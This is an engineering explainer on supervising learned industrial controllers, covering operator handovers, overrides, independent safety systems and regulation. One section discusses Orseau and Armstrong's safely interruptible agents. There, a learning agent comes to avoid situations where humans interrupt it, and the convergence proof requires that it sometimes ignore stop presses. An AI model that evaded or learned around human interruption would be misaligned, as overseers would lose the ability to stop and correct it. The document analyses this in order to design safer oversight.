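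Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the training algorithm, called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming. It typically needs about 30 learning trials in a simulator, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president. Yokogawa and JSR's original joint statement (Yokogawa, 2022) lists the checks that followed. Engineers used past records to check whether control was stable and how the controller responded to problems. With live data, they also checked product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. If the engineers could not explain the controller's behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they went back to training.

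For the next six months, operators reviewed the recommendations and typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system. One decision every 15 minutes would be about 17,500 over that period. The companies do not report how many recommendations the operators rejected or why, although those reasons would be the best available evidence of whether the objective left something out.

The controller then ran the two valves by itself for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January 2022 until a scheduled shutdown on 21 February. The companies had required at least 30 days. No operator took over manually, and no product fell outside its specification. According to Chemical Processing, product quality was the same as in an average period of normal operation.

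Plant staff told Yokogawa that during those 35 days operators telephoned several times to ask if they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Six months of entering its recommendations had evidently not shown them everything it would do. One possible reason is that in advisory mode an operator can reject an unusual move, and then nobody sees how the plant would react to it or what the controller would do next.

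A 35-day run is also weak evidence about rare problems. If problems that require a takeover happen at random, a plant that averages one every 12 days still has about a 5% chance of going 35 days without any.

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials later reported that the controller had kept the column stable for nearly a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C (Yokogawa, 2023). They said that it used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the column's total steam use may have fallen by less than 40%. The companies give no quantities of steam, and they do not describe a trial that alternated between the two kinds of control, as the chiller trial did.

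The companies' accounts also disagree about which model was running. The 2023 statement says that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and cites this as evidence of robustness. Yokogawa's account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day run. Unless the two accounts refer to different shutdowns, most of the year's results came from a different model from the one that operators had tested by hand.

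Sakura told Control Global in 2026 that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model. By the same reasoning as before, this makes an average of more than one such problem every 16 months unlikely. This is much stronger evidence than the 35-day run, but the estimate depends on what the company counts as a problem and treats all versions of the model as one.

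All the published results come from the companies involved or from articles by or sponsored by Yokogawa. The closest thing to an outside source is a Japanese government document from March 2021, *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）*, which describes seven AI systems for industrial plants. It dates from before the controller ran the column and contains no results. It is not fully independent either, because the project's leaders at Yokogawa and JSR had both served on the committee that wrote the government's guideline for assessing such systems.

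The document does list what the developers intended to test. According to the English version from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency, the controller had to stay within the equipment's safe operating range, give stable output under various conditions, maintain quality and use energy more efficiently than before. The list omits wear on the valves and effects on the units that supply the waste heat. Nothing suggests that either got worse, but the controller could have met every listed requirement even if they had.

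### Later deployments

Yokogawa (2025) announced that several controllers trained with the same algorithm were running part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control acid gas removal. A liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then drives these gases out of the liquid. Engineers trained and evaluated the controllers in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases.

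Initial results show that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way when these results were announced. Using less amine and steam could leave more acid gas in the product. The announcement reports better stability but gives no purity figures for the treated gas, so it does not show whether the plant now runs closer to its purity limit.

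Such controllers may soon be easier to install. In November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) announced a version of its CENTUM plant control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard.

### Testing the specification itself

A controller can achieve its written objective within its written limits and still run a plant in a way people would not be content with, so the specification needs testing as well as the controller. In the invented chilled-water example, the controller that chooses 12 °C makes the building damp, yet it would pass every test against its specification. Its model correctly predicts that warmer water saves energy, a simulator confirms the saving, and a proof shows that the setpoint never leaves the permitted range. It would also pass DEPLOY-RL's evaluation if the score used only the same limits.

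An operator who has always chosen 7 °C would probably object to 12 °C, and engineers need to ask for the reason before they treat the disagreement as a mistake by either side. They could work through the disagreements as follows:

1. Run the controller on past or live data without acting on its choices, and record where they differ from the operators' choices.
2. Group the differences by conditions. A difference of 1 °C on every humid afternoon may matter more than a single difference of 4 °C.
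3. Show operators examples from each group and ask what they would expect after a day, and after a month, of running the plant the controller's way.
4. If an answer mentions an outcome that the specification omits, add a limit or a reward term for it and run the same cases again.

In the chiller trial, the team compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the old rule-based controller, and so found that some limits were too tight. Both controllers also broke some of the written limits at times, which was another sign that those limits were too tight.

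To find missing limits, engineers can list what the new controller does that the old one never did. In the trial, this list would have included running the cooling towers harder. The team could have shown the list to maintenance staff and to people who live near the towers, who might have known of a reason not to run them that hard.

Plant data can also reveal outcomes that nobody thought to mention. The chiller controller left 126 of the available measurements unused. Engineers could compare these between days under the learned controller and days under the old one, and investigate any that had shifted. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about six would appear to shift by chance alone, so a shift would not prove harm. The comparison would also miss slow changes such as fouling.

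Reviewing disagreements between the operators and the controller will miss errors they share. At a wastewater plant, operators who want to save electricity may lower the oxygen setpoint just as a learned controller would. If the plant has no nitrous oxide sensor, they may accept every recommendation while emissions of the gas rise. A few weeks of measurements with a borrowed sensor might reveal the increase, which six months in advisory mode would not.

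## How do operators notice a problem and take back control?

Testing will miss some specification gaps, which will appear only once the controller is running the plant. A person or other software then has to take over from the controller, which engineers call a handover. A handover can prevent harm only if someone notices the problem in time.

### The steps of a handover

Suppose the office cooling plant is running on a humid afternoon, and the learned controller is holding the chilled water at 11 °C. Software can detect an exceeded limit, a lost connection or a failed sensor. But if nobody set a limit for humidity, no alarm sounds, and the problem continues until an operator notices damp walls or a tenant complains.

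The operator then has to decide whether switching controllers would help. If a chiller has broken down, the baseline controller may do no better than the learned one. The decision takes longer if the operator needs permission. Operators of the butadiene column apparently thought they needed it, since they telephoned to ask if they could stop the controller.

The switch is usually quick, but the transfer needs care. The baseline controller may immediately set the water temperature to 7 °C, and a sudden drop of four degrees could drive every chiller to full load. Engineers can limit the change to half a degree every five minutes, which spreads the drop over 40 minutes. An idle PID loop can also cause a jump, because its integral term may have kept growing while its output had no effect. Engineers prevent this by making the idle loop track the output in use, so that it starts from that value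 when it takes over. A gradual transfer may be too slow in an emergency, so the plant also needs a fast one.

The plant takes time to return to normal after a handover, so Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each one when they compared energy use in the chiller trial.

Finally, someone has to decide when the learned controller may return. In the Darmstadt heating network, it returned automatically once the tank temperature was back in range. This saves effort but can hide a recurring fault. If the controller pushes the temperature out of range every few hours and the baseline corrects it each time, each incident appears resolved. Engineers could allow one automatic return a day and require a person to find the cause after a second removal.

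### Google's move to direct control

Google's data centres provide an early example of a learned controller that moved from advice to direct control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cooling recommendation system that DeepMind and Google built in 2016. Operators checked its recommendations and carried them out by hand. They learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but told the developers that this process took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

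In the new system, neural networks in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system then sent the best permitted actions to the data centre.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Before an action is taken, the software discards any options in which it has low confidence, and the cloud system and the local control system each check the chosen action against their own constraints. During operation, the system monitors continuously for violations, and the cloud and the plant communicate constantly. If the controller violates a constraint, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. On-site rules serve as a backup, and a human override takes precedence over the controller's actions.

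The automatic checks rely on written limits and the networks' own confidence, so only an operator using the override can respond directly to an outcome that nobody wrote down.

Google also restricted the controller to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings in exchange for safety and reliability. Such a range can also protect outcomes missing from the specification, but Gamble and Gao planned to widen it as the technology matured, which would remove some of that protection.

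According to the company's own figures, cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30% better nine months later. This comparison with past performance may also include the effects of other changes at the data centres. The chiller trial reduced such effects by alternating controllers from day to day. The announcement does not include figures on how often operators used the override or the automatic fallback took over.

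### Who could switch off the chiller controller

In the later chiller trial, the rule-based controller ran each plant by default. The learned controller could send setpoints, but they took effect only after an operator of the building-management system flipped a switch.

Software removed the learned controller if it violated a constraint by more than the tolerated amount, or if a bug or conflicting constraints kept it from producing any action. The development team and Trane could each also remove it by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual removal, Trane had to flip the switch again before the controller could resume.

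Discomfort is a low threshold for taking back control, which is useful because people can act on a worry that the constraints don't cover. But the published rules let only the two technical parties do this. A facility manager or tenant who noticed damp would presumably have had to persuade one of them.

Luo and colleagues report that they discovered some data problems only by watching the controller closely or by noticing that the plant had removed it. Because each site alternated daily between the learned and baseline controllers, it practised the handover regularly and kept the baseline in working order. A plant that runs its learned controller for years without a break may not discover that the baseline no longer suits the equipment until it has to switch back.

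### How much time people have

A controller can shorten the time available for a handover without violating any limit. Suppose the liquid in a tank starts to rise by 0.5 percentage points a minute, and an automatic shutdown, or trip, stops the plant at 80%. If the tank normally runs at 60%, people have

(80 − 60) / 0.5 = 40 minutes

If an optimiser has moved normal operation to 68%, because it is more profitable to run closer to the limit, they have

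(80 − 68) / 0.5 = 24 minutes

The objective counts the extra profit but not the 16 minutes lost. Time to respond is therefore an omitted outcome too.

An alarm at 75% would sound ten minutes before the trip in both cases. The lower starting level helps only if an operator notices the rise before the alarm sounds, and the operator has 30 minutes to do so in the first case and 14 in the second. If the operator needs eight minutes to find the cause after the alarm, and a valve needs four more to stop the rise, the alarm comes two minutes too late to prevent the trip.

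Setting the alarm at 73% would give operators 14 minutes before the trip. But ordinary fluctuations will carry a tank that runs at 68% past 73% more often than one that runs at 60%, and operators tend to ignore alarms that sound often. Engineers could instead set the alarm on the estimated time to the trip. An alarm set at 30 minutes would sound at 65% in the tank that runs at 60%, and as soon as the steady rise was detected in the tank that runs at 68%.

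How long operators need to take back control depends partly on how closely they have been following the process. Bainbridge (1983) writes in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system has to build the same understanding during the emergency. Forty minutes is enough time for this, but twenty-four may not be, and ten minutes after an alarm almost certainly is not.

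### Why an override may go unused

Bainbridge's paper is about conventional automation, but much of it applies to learned controllers. Her central irony is that a more advanced control system may depend more on its human operator, who is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, including watching for failures. Citing vigilance experiments, she writes that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely mostly on alarms. An outcome that nobody specified usually has no alarm, so noticing it depends on the sustained watching that people do poorly.

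Keeping a log does not ensure that operators notice a problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it, as a PID loop does with a fouling heat exchanger. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems monitor unusual movements of process variables and fail obviously.

Even an operator who notices a strange setpoint may not object. One Google operator told Gamble and Gao that it was amazing to see the system use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. The operator was probably right to admire this, since it reduced the energy needed for cooling. But an operator who has seen several odd setpoints turn out well has reason to trust the next one, even if it saves energy by making a building damp.

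The operator also has no good way to check the computer's decisions. Bainbridge argues that if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, then expecting a person to judge which of its decisions to accept is "an impossible task". The task is less difficult when the problem is a specification gap. An operator may not be able to tell whether 11 °C is the cheapest setpoint, but can still notice that the archive smells damp.

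Operators also lose skill when they stop practising. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, yet has to take over when something unusual is wrong with the plant. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants relied on skills their staff had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have.

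"Ironies of Automation" suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. With a learned setpoint controller, operators could choose the setpoints themselves for an hour while the ordinary control loops keep the process at those values. The plant loses some energy savings during this practice, and operators learn little about rare conditions unless a simulator reproduces them.

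### Experiments in simulated control rooms

*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a more recent study of supervisory work, still describes the problem that Bainbridge identified: people who watch reliable automation may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested whether better tools help operators handle faults. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87 of them. One group had basic alarms and paper procedures. A second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, a third had that system and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI assistant. The assistant detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed the steps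 to recover.

In the two simpler scenarios, part of the pressure control or the nitrogen supply failed. The researchers measured how long participants took to switch a nitrogen valve from automatic to manual, a small handover of control to the operator. The group with the assistant switched and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone, and these differences were highly significant.

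In the third scenario, cooling failed and many alarms sounded at once. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a field operator could repair the cooling. The assistant made no clear difference to performance. Fewer participants in the group with filtered alarms than in the group with basic ones let the reactor reach its high-high temperature alarm (p = 0.034). That evidence is weak, because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between these two groups and would expect one or two to reach the usual 5% threshold by chance.

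*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 47 participants in the same kind of simulated plant. Those who received AI recommendations reported less workload and showed better awareness of the situation. The two studies come from one research project, so they are not fully independent.

Researchers can get closer to real conditions by recruiting professionals instead of students, who have not spent years watching a controller that rarely fails. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes a nuclear simulator study with 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators. The researchers simulated a leak in a steam generator and paused the exercise after the diagnosis and again after the corrective actions to ask participants about the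 state of the plant. A similar test could measure how well operators understand a plant after a learned controller has run it for a month.

The scenarios in the formaldehyde experiments were equipment and control faults that the designers knew about and had written procedures for. A specification gap may involve no fault, set off no alarm and have no written procedure, so people would probably respond to one more slowly than participants did in these experiments.

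### What an override can reveal

When an operator overrides a controller that has broken no limit, the specification may be missing something. For example, an operator might write, "14:10, controller setpoint 11 °C, I set 7 °C, archive smells damp." This entry shows that the specification omits dampness in the archive, which months of energy data would not reveal.

The record should contain the controller's proposed setpoint, the setpoint the plant actually used, the conditions at the time, and the operator's reason in their own words. Someone should add what happened over the following days, because harms such as damp take time to appear or clear. The software can fill in most of this, which matters because a busy operator will not complete a long form.

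Amazu and colleagues note that plant logs record manual interventions but that people rarely analyse them. For a learned controller, a process engineer could review the overrides each week with one of the controller's developers and the operators who intervened. Maintenance staff should join them when an override involved equipment problems, and someone should bring complaints from tenants or neighbours. Reviewers who are judged only on energy savings will be tempted to treat every override as a mistake.

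Some overrides are mistakes, and others have more to do with the operator's job than with the controller. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. They may have disliked a boring job or known something about the process. She also cites an observation that people overrode a computer much more often under a heavy workload, so reviewers should compare overrides made under similar workloads.

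Differences between operators can also be informative. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that variation in how people work is indispensable, although the human factors field often treats it as something to eliminate. If one shift overrides the controller on humid days and another never does, the reviewers should ask the first shift what it has noticed before telling it to conform.

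A lack of overrides is much harder to interpret. If each harmful episode has a 10% chance of prompting an override, twenty episodes would pass without one about 12% of the time. If nobody in the control room can perceive the harm, it will never prompt an override, so a lack of overrides is no evidence against it. Operators may also hold back because they think they lack permission or expect nobody to read their reasons. Reviewers can ask operators about a sample of days without overrides.

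### How overrides distort learning

A controller that keeps learning may also learn from operators' overrides, sometimes with bad results. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. These interruptions roughly halve the value of going outside, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

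Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Both Q-learning and another common method, Sarsa, estimate the total future reward Q of taking an action in a given state. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · (highest Q available in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ · (Q of the action actually taken in the next state)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. If a person overrides the next action, Sarsa includes the override in its estimate, whereas Q-learning uses the best action instead. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, and that Sarsa does so after a small change to its update. They leave open whether all policy-search methods can be changed to do the same. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), interruptions also affect policy-gradient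 methods, which adjust a policy directly, although a simple modification sometimes solves the problem.

The proof has a condition that a plant could hardly accept. The algorithm must keep exploring the states in which people interrupt it, so the agent must sometimes carry on after someone has pressed the button. The probability that it obeys approaches 1 only over time. One permitted schedule is

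probability of obeying at step t = 1 − c / log(t)

where log is the natural logarithm and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1 and a step every five minutes, the controller would still ignore about 9% of presses after a year. A smaller c reduces this share but also slows exploration. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which considers several agents learning together, also notes that safe interruption with Q-learning depends on conditions about exploration. A plant can avoid the problem by exploring in a simulator and keeping the policy fixed during operation.

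Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is already correct. When there is a specification gap, the reward is wrong, and the overrides may contain the missing information. In the invented chilled-water example, water at 12 °C saves 24 units of energy cost compared with 6 °C, water at 9 °C saves 12, and water at 7 °C saves 4. Suppose operators replace 12 °C with 7 °C on 70% of occasions and accept 9 °C. Proposing 12 °C then saves only 10 units on average, so an algorithm that takes the overrides into account learns to choose 9 °C, which is close to the true optimum, while one that ignores them keeps proposing 12 °C.

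Overrides are still an unreliable training signal, because an algorithm that counts them learns when people intervene but not why. If nobody is present at night to object, it will learn to choose 9 °C by day and 12 °C at night. It is safer for people to read the reasons for the overrides and add humidity to the specification.

Operator overrides could also distort the method used in the chiller trial. Its networks learned from what happened in the 15 minutes after each action. Suppose the controller sets the chillers to 49 °F, which would bring the supply water to 47 °F, above its 45 °F limit. An operator intervenes after five minutes, and the water never exceeds 44.8 °F. Unless the software accounts for the intervention, the networks learn to treat 49 °F as a safe setting. This is the opposite of the error in the warehouse, where interruptions made a good action look bad.

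Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted periods is also likely to introduce bias. If operators intervene whenever 49 °F starts to cause trouble, deletion leaves only the occasions when it caused none. Engineers can instead keep these records, mark when the override happened, and train the networks on the setpoints the plant used, although they still won't know how warm the water would have become if the operator hadn't intervened.

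### Advisory or closed-loop mode

In advisory mode, an operator can reject a harmful setpoint before it has any effect. But reviewing recommendations takes a lot of work, as the Google operators complained. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and an operator who spent one minute on each would need almost five hours. With that workload, people are likely to accept recommendations without thinking, which still takes effort but adds little protection.

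Operators can also lose some skill when a computer only advises them. Bainbridge writes that people who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking about the problem. She also cites a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

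Closed-loop mode removes this work and can respond faster, but a harmful setpoint takes effect before anyone considers it. Closed-loop mode suits frequent, small, reversible adjustments, provided operators keep practising and the baseline controller remains ready. Advisory mode suits decisions that are rare or hard to undo, such as changing the order in which chillers run for the next few weeks.

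A plant can combine autonomous control with operator approval. The controller could adjust chilled water between 6 and 9 °C without approval and request it before going any higher. If requests came only a few times a week, the operator would have time to think about each one, and the reasons for refusing would go straight into the override record. The arrangement works only if engineers choose the boundary well, because if harm can occur at 8 °C, the controller could still choose that temperature without requesting approval.

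## What must stay independent of the learned controller?

An override protects the plant only if somebody uses it. Plants therefore install separate safety equipment that can, for example, stop the feed to a tank that is about to overflow, even when the operator is busy and the learned controller is wrong. Engineers keep this equipment independent of the controller so that a single fault cannot both cause the danger and disable the protection.

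### Layers of protection

A plant usually has several layers of protection against a hazard such as an overflowing tank. The first is the design of the process, such as a pump too weak to fill the tank quickly. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the international process-industry standard for safety instrumented systems (IEC 61511), notes that an inherently safe design is usually the best protection. The second layer is the ordinary control system, which holds the level at its setpoint. If that fails, an alarm alerts the operator. If the level keeps rising, the safety instrumented system shuts the feed valve. A wall around the tank, called a bund, contains any spill.

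A learned setpoint controller and its internal constraints belong to the ordinary control layer. The constraints rely on the same sensors, data and software as the controller's decisions, so they do not count as a separate layer.

### What has to be separate

*Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide by The 61508 Association, lists four parts of a safety system that engineers need to consider separating: the sensors, the logic solver (the computer that determines when to act), the final control elements such as valves, and the wiring.

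A shared sensor can undo most of the protection. Suppose that something in the control layer pushes the tank towards overflowing once in ten years, and that the safety system fails on 1% of those occasions. The tank then overflows 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. Now suppose that one in ten of those occasions happens because the level sensor reads too low, and that the safety system uses the same sensor. On those occasions it always fails, because it receives the same false reading. The frequency becomes

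0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0109 a year

which is about eleven times as high, although nine out of ten causes have nothing to do with the sensor. A shared valve has a similar effect. If it sticks open, it both causes the level to rise and prevents the safety system from stopping the feed.

Separate logic also matters because engineers change control software much more often than safety software, as the Association points out. A learned controller changes even more often if it retrains daily. If it shared a computer with the safety system, engineers would have to show after each change that the safety functions still worked.

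Plants separate the two systems to different degrees. In the oldest arrangement, the systems are not connected. In other plants, they exchange data over a simple serial link or share a network, and some also share the workstation engineers use to program them. In a few plants, both run on the same controller. The Association reported in 2017 that shared networks were becoming more common, and that cyber security risks rise as the systems become more integrated.

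A learned controller can read data from the safety system over a one-way link, but it should not be able to write to that system. Otherwise it could change the level at which the feed valve shuts, bypass the shutdown or reset it. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, advises in an undated guide that a shutdown should not reset itself without adequate justification. If the shutdown did reset itself, the learned controller could start refilling the tank as soon as the level dropped, and repeat the incident.

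HSE also asks engineers to consider shared power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and staff. A technician who misunderstands how to calibrate a level sensor may make the same mistake on both systems.

Even a fully separate safety system depends on assumptions about how the plant runs. Suppose the system shuts the feed valve four minutes after the level passes 80%. If a blocked outlet makes the level rise by 4 percentage points a minute, the level stops at 96%. If the learned controller has increased the feed by half, the level rises by 6 points a minute and the tank overflows before the valve shuts. Every component works as designed, but the design assumed a lower feed rate. Engineers therefore need to check the safety system's response time before they let the controller use a wider range of setpoints.

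### How a controller can raise the demand rate

Engineers call each occasion on which the safety system has to act a demand. The frequency of the hazard is

H = D × PFD

where D is the number of demands a year and PFD is the probability of failure on demand. With 0.1 demands a year and a PFD of 0.01, the hazard occurs 0.001 times a year, as in the tank example.

An optimiser can increase D without touching the safety system. In an earlier example, a tank normally ran at 60% and shut down at 80%, until an optimiser moved normal operation to 68%. Suppose a disturbance large enough to raise the level by 20 points happens once in ten years, and one large enough to raise it by 12 points happens once a year. The move then increases demands from 0.1 to 1 a year. The hazard rises from 0.001 overflows a year, the one in a thousand years that the owners expected, to 0.01, or one in a hundred years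 on average.

Multiplying D by the PFD becomes less accurate as demands become more frequent. Suppose the safety system develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and staff test it every year. Each fault lasts six months on average before a test finds it, so the system is out of order 1% of the time. With twelve demands a year, the formula gives 0.12 overflows a year, or one every eight years. But if staff repair the system after the first overflow, it cannot cause overflows more often than it breaks down, which is once in 50 years. The error is smaller at one demand a year. If demands arrive at random, a fuller calculation gives 0.0074 overflows a year, compared with 0.00097 at 0.1 demands a year, so the risk is nearly eight times as high, rather than ten times as the formula predicts. HSE sets the boundary between low and high demand at one a year, above which engineers use the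 safety system's failure rate per hour instead.

The owners can restore the original risk by returning the tank to 60%, which gives up the extra profit. They can also install a safety system with a PFD of 0.001, which is a much harder standard to meet. A third option is to rely on the operator. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to respond correctly to an alarm is 1 in 10, so an alarm that is independent of the other layers would give

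1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

However, this figure assumes a well-designed system. An alarm that sounds too late for the operator to prevent the shutdown, as in the earlier example, does not reduce the number of demands.

A learned controller can also reduce demands on the safety system by keeping the level steadier, but HSE limits how much of this reduction owners can claim. Owners may not assume that an ordinary control system fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. If their safety case depends on a lower rate, HSE treats the control system as safety-related, and its designers have to justify that rate. An owner therefore cannot install a cheaper safety system just because the learned controller had a good year.

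Counting shutdowns is a slow way to detect an increase in demands. If the rate rises from 0.1 to one demand a year, a plant still has a 37% chance of getting through its first year without a shutdown. Two shutdowns in a year are much stronger evidence, because the chance of that at the old rate is only about 0.5%. Engineers can learn more quickly by comparing how often the level passes 75% before and after the learned controller takes over.

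### What a safety system leaves untouched

A safety system acts when a measurement crosses a limit set for a known hazard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the standard definition of a safety function, which is to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". No such event occurs when a building slowly becomes damp, fans are noisy, a compressor wears out two years early or a batch of paper is slightly too moist.

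Emissions can rise a long way without crossing a limit. Suppose a furnace shuts down when a pollutant in its exhaust reaches 200 milligrams per cubic metre. If a controller saves fuel by letting the average rise from 120 to 180, the furnace emits 50% more of the pollutant at the same exhaust flow, and the safety system never acts. Lowering the limit to 150 would make the furnace shut down repeatedly. Each shutdown wastes fuel and product, and restarting carries risks. An annual emissions budget in the controller's specification would be a better way to limit this increase.

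Functional safety defines harm to include damage to property and the environment. But a shutdown suits sudden events, and most of the outcomes that learned controllers' specifications omit build up slowly.

### Standards for safety systems and for AI

IEC 61511 covers a safety instrumented system from its sensors to its final elements, and from the first hazard assessment to decommissioning. IEC describes its publications as recommendations and says that local process-safety regulations take precedence over IEC 61511. The standard is therefore mandatory only where a law, regulator, permit or contract requires it. The 2016 edition added requirements on managing changes and assessing security risks. Both are relevant to a learned controller because installing one changes the demands on the safety system and may add a network connection.

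ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that describes methods and risks rather than setting requirements. The Indian standard reproduces it unchanged. The report gives an example classification of AI by its relation to safety functions. Levels A and B cover AI inside a safety system or in its development. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by increasing or decreasing the demand rate. Level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

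The optimised tank belongs at level C. Its controller cannot write to the safety system, but it makes that system act ten times as often. Separate hardware alone is therefore not enough for level D.

For levels A to C, the classification allows learning only during development, while level D can include learning in operation. A controller that can change the demand rate and retrains daily, as the one in the chiller trial did, would not meet the conditions for level C. The owners would have to freeze the policy and treat each new version as a separate development, or restrict the controller so that it could not affect the demand rate.

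The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show it is safe. Existing standards are enough for the first class but need additional methods for the second. For the third, according to the report, no adequate methods were known at levels A to C when it came out in 2024. The report places deep learning models mostly in the second or third class. An owner who cannot show that a neural network belongs in the second class therefore has a strong reason to rely on conventional equipment for protection.

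According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a controller that learns by exploring at random while connected to a dangerous process poses at least as much risk as a robot exploring its surroundings. The text recommends a supervisor that keeps an AI system within safe limits, but notes that simple limits can be so tight that the system just imitates the limiter.

ISO and IEC are turning this work into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, the first part sets requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. These requirements cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The second case fits a learned setpoint controller best. The third part, which gives examples, was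 still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

### Government guidance

Nine agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

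CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, with owners setting performance and safety thresholds for switching. They also advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

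In their first recommendation, the agencies say "limit" rather than "prohibit", and elsewhere they suggest thresholds at which a person has to step in. A controller that adjusts chilled water within a narrow range and needs approval to leave it would fit that approach, although a strict reading of the first recommendation would keep most learned controllers in advisory mode.

The agencies prefer architectures in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the system has no lasting connection into the plant. This works well for an advisory controller, whose recommendations a person can enter by hand. But a closed-loop controller in the cloud has to send commands back. Engineers can restrict that return path to a short list of setpoints, which the local control system checks before use, and provide no route to the safety system.

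CISA and its partners also ask owners to include in their existing safety procedures the ways an AI system can fail and the steps for bypassing it. For the tank, the hazard team would have to consider a controller that stops sending setpoints, one that sends wrong ones, and one that works perfectly at 68%. The team could easily miss the last case because the controller has not failed.

### The EU AI Act

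The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its strictest duties for plant controllers apply to high-risk systems, and a controller can fall into this category in two ways. It can be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that EU product law covers and that needs an independent conformity assessment.

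The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Software that shuts down a district-heating boiler when its pressure gets too high meets the first part of this definition. An optimiser that only chooses the boiler's cheapest temperature has no safety function, so its status depends on whether its failure would cause such danger. If a separate safety system reliably stops the boiler, the owner has a good argument that it would not. That argument is weaker if the optimiser makes the safety system act ten times as often. For critical infrastructure, the Act's preamble describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for it to function. An ordinary setpoint optimiser would usually fall outside that description.

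A chemical plant such as the one with the butadiene column is not on the list of critical infrastructure, so its controller would count as high-risk only through the product route.

The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for problems, disregard or override its output and stop it safely. The organisation using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Operators who believe they must telephone for permission to stop a controller probably lack that authority.

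A 2026 amendment reportedly postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, which includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Owners should check the amended text for changes to both the dates and the definitions.

### Do these texts ask whether the objective is complete?

The AI Act comes closest to a binding check. It requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider who did this well might discover that an energy-saving controller makes a building damp enough to harm the people inside. The requirement usually wouldn't cover wasted steam or early wear, or any controller that is not high-risk.

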